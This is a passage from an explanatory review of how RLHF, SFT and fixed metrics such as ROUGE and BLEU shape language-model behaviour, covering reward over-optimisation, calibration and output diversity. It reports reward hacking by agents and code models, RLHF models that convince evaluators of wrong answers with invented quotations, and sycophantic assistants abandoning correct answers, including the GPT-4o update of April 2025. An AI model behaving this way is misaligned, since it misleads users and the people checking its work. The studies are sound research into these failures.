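The study's main limitation is that its judges were language models rather than people, and they may have length biases of their own. All its experiments also used small models, and only one of its three datasets recorded deliberate human choices. The summarisation study, which had human judges and larger differences in quality, attributed about a third of RLHF's advantage to length, which leaves a substantial improvement. Length also isn't always a flaw, because a fuller answer can be more informative.

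Careful data selection can sometimes remove the bias toward longer answers. The researchers balanced the Stack Exchange data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, and trained a new reward model on it. RLHF then produced answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the SFT model, and the automated judges preferred them to those from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. The same method failed on the other two datasets. On WebGPT, the new reward model predicted people's choices only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance, which suggests that the dataset contained little besides length for a reward model to learn from.

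### What preference training adds in newer models

Most developers now use both SFT and preference training. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes models, lists the training stages of several recent open models. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, and the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 all went through SFT and later DPO, with reinforcement learning before or after DPO.

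Two of the institute's reports give scores after each stage, so they show what the preference stage adds. Both use AlpacaEval 2, a test that grew out of AlpacaFarm. A language model compares each answer with one from a reference model, and the win rate includes a correction for length. The table combines results for Tülu 3 from *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) with results for the reasoning versions of Olmo 3 from *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025).

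| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 12.4% | 33.5% | 34.5% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 26.3% | 49.6% | 49.8% |
| Tülu 3 405B | 30.4% | 49.8% | 51.4% |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 43.9% | 50.6% | 52.1% |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 69.1% | 78.6% | 74.2% |

Preference training raised every model's score, by about 20 points for Tülu 3 and by 7 to 10 for Olmo 3. These gains are too large to be noise, since Ettinger and colleagues found that scores on this test typically varied by about 1.2 points between repeated runs. The test also corrects for length, so the gains are less likely than the earlier win rates to reflect a preference for long answers.

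The final stage, RLVR, improved these scores much less, and it made the largest Olmo model somewhat worse at general chat. Ettinger and colleagues later extended that model's reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300 and released the result as Olmo 3.1. Its score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, but its AlpacaEval score fell by another 5 points to 69.1%, the same as after SFT.

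These figures are better evidence for preference training in general than for RLHF, because both projects used DPO and Tülu 3's preference data were synthetic. Lambert and colleagues chose DPO for its simplicity and efficiency over more costly experiments with methods such as PPO. An automated judge may also favor the same kinds of answers as the models that helped create the training data, so the gains might be smaller with human judges.

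DPO improved Tülu 3's chat score but lowered its average result on six safety tests at all three sizes, from 93.1 to 87.2 for the smallest model. That model's score on grade-school mathematics problems rose from 76.2 to 84.3.

The supervised stage has also changed since InstructGPT, when contractors wrote many of the demonstrations. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o wrote the solutions to about 220,000 synthetic mathematics problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 35,000 Python programs. Both models were very likely trained partly on human preferences, so an SFT model that imitates their answers inherits some of the results of that training without being trained on preference pairs itself. Comparisons between SFT and later stages may therefore understate how much preference data has contributed to modern models.

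## Is a learned reward better than a fixed metric?

Learned rewards have produced better summaries than word-overlap formulas such as ROUGE, although BLEU, another such formula, did surprisingly well in a 2025 experiment with good reference answers. But a learned reward only approximates what people want, and a model that optimises it too hard eventually gets worse. Developers usually trust a program more than a learned reward when the program can check the answer, as in mathematics and code.

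### A summariser trained on ROUGE

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a small neural network to summarise CNN and Daily Mail articles, first by imitating the sites' own summaries and then by reinforcement learning. The reward was ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE that counts matching words in the same order. The baseline for each sampled summary was the score of a second summary that the model wrote by always choosing the most probable word.

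Five people then rated each summary of 100 test articles from 1 to 10, without knowing which model had written it.

| Training | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning on ROUGE | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both objectives together | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Reinforcement learning on ROUGE raised the ROUGE score, but people found the summaries much harder to read and somewhat less relevant. For an article about the racing driver Jenson Button missing a Grand Prix, the ROUGE-trained model's summary started well and then broke down into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has" and "In 11 races". It still scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, which counts matching single words, against 41.6 for the imitation model's summary.

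A fixed metric can be useful in combination with example summaries, as the last row of the table shows. Training on ROUGE alone was harmful, but when Paulus and colleagues kept the imitation objective alongside it, the model wrote complete sentences again and people rated it slightly above the imitation model. The study did not compare this combination with a learned reward.

### Choosing summaries by ROUGE or by reward model

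Stiennon and colleagues made that comparison using best-of-N sampling. Their 1.3-billion-parameter SFT model generated N summaries of a Reddit post, with N up to 2,048, and they kept the one with the highest score from either ROUGE or a reward model. Labellers compared the chosen summary with the Reddit user's own. A larger N selects more strongly for whatever the score measures, so with a better measure, summaries should keep improving up to a larger N.

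With ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level than with any of the three reward models tested, and then declined much faster. ROUGE was also least useful for comparing the best summaries. It agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs of summaries from the SFT models, but on only about 50% of pairs from the RLHF model, the rate expected by chance. The larger reward model agreed with labellers on 62% of the RLHF pairs, about as often as two labellers agreed with each other.

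Stiennon and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Böhm and colleagues that made the comparison using reinforcement learning. Böhm's team learned a reward from human ratings of 2,500 news summaries. People preferred summaries from the model trained on that reward to summaries from a model trained on ROUGE.

### BLEU with better references

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller gap between a learned reward and a fixed metric with modern models. They tested both on about 900 pairs of chatbot answers that users had compared. BLEU, given five reference answers written by language models, picked the answer users preferred 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for a reward model with 8 billion parameters and 65.1% for always picking the longer answer.

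They then trained three models on 5,000 prompts, using either BLEU or that reward model as the reward. In both cases they used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt and scores each relative to the others. The table gives average scores on four tests of instruction following.

| Starting model | Before training | SFT | BLEU reward | Learned reward |
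|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

The learned reward did slightly better than BLEU on both Qwen models and slightly worse on Llama, where SFT beat both. Human evaluators rated models trained with the two rewards about equally. As a control, Chang and colleagues trained the Qwen models on random rewards. The larger one barely improved, to 35.3, and the smaller one fell to 25.8, so BLEU must have provided real information.

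Much of that information comes from the references. With a single reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, BLEU agreed with users more than 72% of the time. With one from a tiny Qwen model, agreement fell to 60.9%, worse than always choosing the longer answer. As with Tülu 3's synthetic training data, learning from a strong model's answers may be an indirect way of using human preferences. BLEU also agreed poorly with people on mathematics, where two equivalent expressions can look different. Each model made only one pass through 5,000 prompts, so the experiment doesn't show whether BLEU would remain a useful reward under the heavier optimisation that exposed ROUGE's weaknesses.

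### Games and simulated robots

Fixed metrics in language tasks are stand-ins for quality, but a video game's score defines success, so matching it would be a good result for a learned reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) hid the score from their agents. People compared pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and the agents trained on a reward model fitted to those comparisons. The researchers then measured the agents' performance by the true score.

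They also ran versions in which a program replaced the human and always chose the clip with more true reward. This separates the effects of human error from the limits of learning from comparisons.

| Task | Learned reward compared with training on the true score |
|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | Nearly matched it with 700 human comparisons |
| Enduro | Beat it with human comparisons |
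| BeamRider and Pong | Matched or came close with 3,300 program-made comparisons |
| Seaquest | Came close with program-made comparisons, but learned more slowly |
| Qbert | Came close with program-made comparisons; failed to clear the first level with human ones |
| Space Invaders and Breakout | Never matched it, though the agents improved substantially |

On Enduro, a racing game, the learned reward beat the game's score because people gave more useful guidance than the score did. An agent making random moves rarely overtakes another car, so it learns little from the score. People tended to prefer any clip that showed progress towards overtaking. But the human results come from a single run per task, so small differences may be due to chance.

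Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. Learned rewards have their clearest advantage on tasks like this, where it is hard to write a formula for good performance.

When the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless rallies, because the reward model had captured only part of the goal. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) extended the method to nine games and again found agents exploiting errors in the learned reward.

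### Too much of a learned reward

Reward models for text make odd mistakes as well. One of Stiennon and colleagues' reward models usually gave a summary a higher score when "What should I do?" was added to the end, even for posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and aren't asking for advice. Such a quirk does little harm until another model is trained to maximise the score. In their experiments, light training against an early reward model improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse, and eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries that labellers liked less.

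Measuring this decline precisely would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model, then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored its outputs with the gold model.

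They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point as d, the square root of the KL divergence. Two formulas fitted the gold score R, which starts at zero:

Best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α describes how quickly the true score rises at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation then reduces it. This β is different from the weight of the KL penalty, which is also written β. Both constants depend on the proxy and the method.

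For best-of-N, the formula peaks at d = α/2β. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, where the gold score is 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25. The KL divergence of best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, so reaching this peak means choosing from about 1,400 answers. With 60,000 answers, d is about 3.16 and the gold score falls to 1.16, even though the chosen answers score higher on the proxy than those chosen at the peak.

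For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is a score of 1.79 at d ≈ 4.5. By d = 12.2 the score is back to zero, so training has produced no net gain. These values of α and β are only illustrative, but Gao and colleagues did test the shape of the best-of-N curve. They chose the formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

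One of their examples uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy's top-scoring answer out of 10 was "A sponge". Out of 100, it was a description of a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher than the sponge and the gold model scored much lower. Out of 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, which the gold model also scored above the sponge, so the gold model's scores are evidently imperfect too.

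Random error in the proxy can't fully explain the decline. If a proxy's score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the two have the same variance, half of any gain in the score is real. Choosing higher-scoring answers would then still improve quality, but by less than expected. Gao and colleagues mainly blame the decline on answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better because that was true of every answer it was trained on.

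Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons both delayed the decline. The KL penalty didn't raise the gold score reached at a given distance from the starting model, and worked much like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. DPO also has this problem, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula to DPO-style methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

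More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much extra preference data helps. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On that curve, going from 600 to about 10,000 comparisons gives about half the improvement of going from 600 to 300,000. Their theory implies that the safe KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Their experiments used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers, not full reinforcement learning.

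### When a program can check the answer

Developers use RLVR for reasoning in large part because of the risk of over-optimisation. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that its reasoning rewards were based on rules because a reward model becomes easier to exploit as training continues. A program that compares a final answer with the known solution gives no extra credit for a confident tone or a longer explanation.

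*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) shows how well a fixed metric can work. The reward came from a formal verifier, a program that checks whether code provably meets its specification, and gave credit for each part of the proof that succeeded. The trained model succeeded on 93.5% of code-generation tasks, compared with 71.0% when trained with a simple pass-or-fail reward, which gives every failed attempt the same score. SFT on the benchmark's own proofs left the model worse than before training. The experiment did not include a learned preference reward, so it does not show how the fixed metric compares with RLHF.

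Checks can also miss errors or reject correct answers. *TritonRL* (2025), on training models to write code for graphics processors, notes that unit tests often miss unusual cases, so a model can learn to pass them without solving the task. In mathematics, simple rules work for numerical answers but can fail to recognise a correct formula written in an unexpected way. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) finds that a strong language model checks such answers better, though it judges correctness rather than human preference.

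*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible and keeping learned rewards for qualities such as open-ended helpfulness. Word-overlap metrics need less computation and are an option when good references exist and training is light. Many requests need more than one kind of reward. If someone asks for a friendly email of under 100 words, a program can count the words but can't easily judge the tone. In the training data for *VerIF* (2025), a study of instruction following, about 78% of the requirements were, like tone, hard for a program to check. Models trained with code checks alone did poorly, and models did best when code checked the countable requirements and a language model judged the rest.

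## Does human approval mean the answers are better?

Human approval is an imperfect guide to whether an answer is correct, honest or fair. In one set of experiments, RLHF made people more likely to accept a model's answers without making the answers more accurate. But much of the problem comes from the feedback itself, and supervised fine-tuning on the same data can do as much harm or more.

### Wrong answers that convince people

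In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) chose two tasks with known correct answers so that they could check people's judgments against those answers.

In the first task, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters received a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, then chose one and wrote an argument for it. The team ran RLHF with two reward models. One was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. The other was trained on judgements from people who assessed answers and arguments without a time limit.

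In the second task, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote Python programs for difficult problems. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This isn't strictly RLHF, but their evaluators also relied mostly on a few simple tests, and the substitute reward agreed with the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators agreed with one another.

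People then judged the models' outputs on 250 questions per task, without knowing which model had produced them. For the reading questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. For the programs, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes each time and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval after training | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
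|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions the models got wrong both before and after RLHF, so it compares how convincing their wrong answers were.

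On one question about open-access journals, both models chose the wrong answer. The SFT model gave a vague argument about publishers' costs, while the RLHF model invented quotations containing economic statistics, and an evaluator cited these as a reason to agree. The RLHF programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The SFT model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% and was easier to recognise as wrong.

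The evaluators had three minutes to judge a passage that most people would need about fifteen minutes to read. They would probably have caught more errors with more time. But visitors to a site like Chatbot Arena, whose choices are a common source of preference data, may spend even less time on an answer.

### Agreeing with the user

An answer can also win approval by telling people what they already believe, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In one example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020, but apologised and changed its answer to India when the user expressed doubt. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when challenged in this way.

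Sharma and colleagues tested whether preference data encourage this behaviour, using 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and they used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though no single feature changed the chance of an answer being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

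The reward model for Claude 2 gave similarly mixed results. Researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and compared the model's scores for persuasive answers that endorsed them with its scores for answers that corrected them. The persuasive answer scored higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. This was a demanding test, because the researchers had used a similar reward model to pick each persuasive answer from 4,096 samples.

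Training against such a reward doesn't always increase sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when it does. For light training, their result is approximately

change in agreement = p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting) / β

Here p is the share of the starting model's answers that agree with a user's false claim, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. Suppose p is 0.3, β is 5, and agreeing answers score 0.5 higher on average than the rest. Training then raises agreement by about 2 percentage points. If p were only 0.02, the rise would be about 0.2 points. If corrections scored higher, agreement would fall. Under heavy training the averages matter less, because a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores can dominate.

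Shapira and colleagues measured this reward gap with public reward models, using 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question. The agreeing answers scored higher on about 30–40% of questions. On those questions, best-of-N sampling made answers more sycophantic as N grew, while on the rest it made them less sycophantic. A model trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than the SFT model it came from.

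Sycophancy comes partly from training before RLHF. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open models from five families on multiple-choice questions. Every base model shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and shifted further when the suggestion was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable stranger.

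Post-training was the main reason models gave up correct answers when users objected. When told "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", three base models generally kept their answers. The released models dropped more than half of their least confident answers, meaning those where they had given the alternative the most probability. In the Tülu 3 family, the SFT model gave in most often and DPO reduced the problem, but in the OLMo 2 family the problem grew at each stage from SFT onwards. These models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first, so larger reasoning models may behave differently.

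*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) points out that sycophancy research doesn't measure how people perceive the answers. One user may see a changed answer as flattery, while another sees it as open-mindedness. But if the first answer was correct and the user gave no reason to doubt it, the change made the answer worse, whatever the user thought.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

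OpenAI encountered this problem in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were using. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of what caused the sycophancy. The company's reinforcement learning combined several rewards, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The account doesn't include an experiment that isolates the effect of each change.

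The update had generally scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive user results. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user tests look good.

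### Five measures of trustworthiness

A well-liked model can fall short in ways other than sycophancy. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) measured five of them at each stage of training. They used four models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters and Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers (SFT), then trained separate copies with PPO and DPO. The percentages in the table are relative changes from the original models, averaged over all four models and both methods.

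| Measure | What the test counted | Overall change | Where the change arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Offensive continuations of a text | Negligible | Slight rise with SFT, then a fall with PPO or DPO |
| Stereotypes | Agreement with 1,152 biased statements | 150% worse | Mostly SFT |
| Ethics | Failure to recognise 983 wrong actions | 31% better | SFT, then further gains from PPO and DPO |
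| Truthfulness | Correct answers to 817 questions about common misconceptions | 25% worse | Mostly SFT |
| Privacy | Disclosure of details the user had asked to keep private | 12% worse | Mostly PPO and DPO |

Only ethics clearly improved, where the failure rate fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO. But every action in that test was immoral, so a model could have scored better just by becoming more likely to say "yes, that is immoral". A greater tendency to say yes would also have made it agree with more stereotypes. The improvement in ethics and the rise in stereotypes may therefore partly reflect the same change, and Li and colleagues suggest sycophancy as an explanation for the latter.

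SFT caused most of the decline in truthfulness and most of the increase in stereotyping, so stopping at SFT, which trains on a fixed dataset, would have avoided little of either. Comparisons between answers may help reduce toxicity. An automatic detector rated 5.7% of the preferred answers as highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones. PPO and DPO can learn from that difference, but SFT can't because it only copies the preferred answers.

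The privacy result is more direct evidence against preference training. In this test, the user shares a personal detail, asks the model to keep it private and then asks the model for it. Li and colleagues suggest that preferences for helpful answers make the model more likely to comply with the latest request. All these findings come from small, older models and one dataset. They show that general preference data can fail to produce trustworthy behaviour, but are less informative about what happens when developers collect data specifically on privacy or bias.

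### Racial bias

Bias that people cannot easily see in an answer is especially hard to correct through their preferences. *Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 8B for such bias with pairs of tweets that had the same meaning, one in African American English and the other in Standard American English. The researchers added the words "He is" after each tweet and compared the probabilities of various character traits as the next word. Each trait's score was the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so zero meant that the dialect made no difference.

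The original model associated very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral traits with Standard American English. Barnhart and colleagues then trained it with DPO, the related method ORPO, and RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model. None of these methods changed the pattern much. DPO raised the trait scores by 0.175 on average, but by similar amounts for most traits. When SFT came first, the average rise was only 0.053. Bias was easier to change when the prompt named a racial group.

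An earlier abstract for *Aligning to What?* made a stronger claim, that in most cases training had worsened both kinds of bias or left them roughly unchanged. The later paper reports only marginal changes. Its training updated a small set of added weights, and updating all the weights might have had more effect. The preference data covered general helpfulness and harmlessness and contained little that would teach a model to treat dialects alike. Translating the data into African American English didn't remove the pattern.

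In 2022, Bai and colleagues, the Anthropic team that created the dataset, reported that their RLHF models expressed more positive sentiment towards all racial and religious groups. They warned that this didn't necessarily mean less bias, since a model can be more positive about every group and still favour some. The models' gender bias closely followed that of the underlying model.

### Confidence that outruns accuracy

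A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Researchers often measure calibration with expected calibration error, which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers. If a model is 90% confident about a group of answers and only 60% are correct, the gap is 0.30.

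OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report is the best-known evidence that post-training can damage calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it for the finding that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) also found worse calibration in newer models when it compared base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. Calibration error rose from 0.017 to 0.264 for Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 0.018 to 0.262 for Llama-3.1-8B. That comparison covers all of post-training, so it can't show how much RLHF contributed.

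Yao and colleagues found that in Tülu 3, the gap in probability between the chosen answer and the next most likely one grew during both SFT and DPO but did not change during the final stage, reinforcement learning. Across the five families, accuracy usually changed by only a few points on three of the four datasets, so most of the extra confidence did not come from extra knowledge.

Models can become overconfident even without human feedback. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that RLVR also made models more overconfident on mathematics problems. SFT can sometimes help. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared copies of a Qwen model trained with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on the same tasks. SFT restored good calibration, while reinforcement learning made the model more accurate but didn't fix its calibration.

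Ordinary preference comparisons give a model little direct incentive to be well calibrated. Someone choosing between two answers can't tell whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy, because judging that takes many answers. Right-or-wrong scoring has a related flaw if "I don't know" and a mistake both score zero, because guessing can then only raise the score.

### What better feedback can fix

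Several of these faults shrink when researchers improve the reward and keep the same training method. When Wen and colleagues repeated their training with true correctness as the reward, accuracy improved and the model's wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. The reinforcement learning algorithm could therefore improve the answers, and the earlier failure came from the reward it was maximising.

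Sharma and colleagues found something similar with best-of-N sampling. They drew 4,096 answers per misconception from a model instructed to be sycophantic, and picked the best by different scores. On the hardest misconceptions, the answer that the Claude 2 reward model scored highest was sycophantic about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always preferred the truth would have picked a sycophantic answer only about 25% of the time, because some sets of samples contained nothing better. Adding a request for truthful answers to the reward model's input reduced sycophancy without new human data.

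This is a reasonable defence of RLHF as a method, but it doesn't show that approval is enough. An ideal judge is available only when somebody already knows the answer, and in many such cases developers can use RLVR instead. When crowdworkers without internet access compared sycophantic answers with helpful corrections, they tended to choose the corrections, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. Giving judges more time may not be enough either, since one of Wen and colleagues' reward models had learned from untimed judgements and still led to more convincing errors. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false claim. They derived the smallest penalty that would stop sycophancy from rising, but using it requires a reliable way to detect such agreement.

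### Whose expectations?

Better fact-checking cannot settle questions on which people reasonably disagree. InstructGPT's contractors often disagreed with one another, yet its reward model gave each answer one score for everybody. If 60% of people prefer direct advice and 40% prefer a gentler approach, training can make nearly every answer direct. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledged that a single default could not suit all of the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week.

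A default does less harm if users can override it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training a model towards one set of values makes overriding it harder. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained one copy of a model towards each side of six such pairs of values, making 12 runs. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama 3.1.

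The researchers then asked new questions, including some about work and family, topics they had left out of training. With no instruction about values, the SFT models soon chose the trained side on nearly every question. They also became worse at answering from the other side when explicitly told to. By the end of SFT, Llama 3.1 could answer almost none of the questions from both sides when told to, and it could rarely even identify which answer matched which value. Written answers showed the same decline, but later.

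DPO and RLHF had similar effects, and a weaker KL penalty made the loss worse. The problem therefore comes from strong training on one-sided data, whether the data are fixed answers or preferences. Dierking and colleagues deliberately made their data one-sided, while commercial models learn from a much wider mixture, so the size of the loss doesn't directly apply to those models.

A little further SFT reversed much of the damage. It used only questions about which answer matched which value, and it raised Llama 3.1's ability to follow both sides from near zero to over 90%. The model still mostly favoured the side it was trained on when the prompt mentioned no values, but users could again get the other side by asking for it.

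## What did the most direct comparison of the two methods find?

In the most direct comparison of the two methods, RLHF gave better answers than SFT on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but its answers to any one prompt were much more alike. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023; presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024) measured quality and variety on models built from the same base. The loss of variety is clearest in repeated summaries of a single text. The advantage on unfamiliar inputs depends on how one measures it.

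### Three ways to measure variety

Two answers can mean the same thing and share almost no words, as "He lost his job" and "His employer let him go" do. Kirk and colleagues therefore used three metrics. Their conference slides describe these as measuring diversity of form, of topic or content, and of logic.

The metric for form is the share of n-grams that are distinct, where an n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. "The dog ran and the dog slept" has seven words, five of them distinct, so its score for single words is 5/7, or 0.71. Five of its six pairs of neighbouring words are distinct, so its score for pairs is 5/6, or 0.83. Kirk and colleagues averaged the scores for runs of one to five tokens.

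Longer texts inevitably repeat more. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) shows the plain score falling almost in a straight line as samples get longer, which would make a wordy model look repetitive. The remedy is to divide the number of distinct tokens by the number that random drawing would produce. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for this expectation-adjusted score (EAD) as

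EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1) / V)^C])

where N is the number of distinct tokens, C is the total number of tokens and V is the size of the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has only 100 words. A random draw of 100 words contains about 63 different ones on average, and a draw of 200 contains about 87. The plain score falls from 0.63 to 0.43, although the same random process produced both texts. EAD is 1 in both cases.

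To measure diversity of content, the model Sentence-BERT turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The diversity score is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of answers. For example, if all three pairs among three answers have a similarity of 0.9, the score is 0.1. If the similarities are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, the average is 0.5 and the score is 0.5. The same calculation for 16 answers uses 120 pairs.

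The logical metric comes from Stasaski and Hearst's *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (2022). It uses a natural language inference (NLI) model to classify pairs of sentences. In the simplest version, a pair scores 1 if the sentences contradict each other, −1 if one implies the other and 0 otherwise. "She moved to Leeds" and "She has never left London" would raise the diversity score, while "She moved to Leeds in May" and "She moved to Leeds" would lower it. Kirk and colleagues fed the NLI model single sentences sampled from the answers, because it was trained on short inputs. A high score isn't necessarily good for summaries, because if two summaries of the same post contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong.

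Kirk and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Tevet and Berant as showing that all three metrics agree well with human judgements of diversity. Other researchers cite the same study as finding that automatic metrics measure diversity less well than people do, and both can be true.

The researchers sampled 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. To measure per-input diversity, they scored each set of 16 outputs and averaged the 500 scores. To measure across-input diversity, they took the first output for each input and scored those 500 outputs as a single set. A model that always writes the same summary of a given post, but a different one for every post, would score low on per-input diversity and high on across-input diversity.

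### The models and the tests

The summarisation models started from LLaMA 7B. Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned it on Reddit users' own summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' experiment, and trained a reward model on preferences from the same project. They then compared summaries from the fine-tuned (SFT) model, from best-of-16 sampling with that model, and from RLHF with PPO and a KL penalty weight β of 0.05.

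The familiar test used new Reddit posts, and the unfamiliar test used CNN and Daily Mail articles. The team chose training settings based on Reddit data alone, so it did not tune the models for the news test.

The SFT baseline may have been weaker than necessary. Kirk and colleagues trained it for one pass through the data and chose the learning rate that gave the lowest loss on reference summaries. The InstructGPT team had found that human ratings kept improving for many passes after this kind of loss stopped falling. To save computation, Kirk and colleagues also froze the first 80% of each summarisation model's layers. In a check on small models, this reduced performance about as much as using the next smaller model size.

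For instruction following they used the SFT and RLHF models that the AlpacaFarm project had released, also based on LLaMA 7B, and tested them on three sets of instructions:

- new instructions generated in the same way as AlpacaFarm's training set, as the familiar test;
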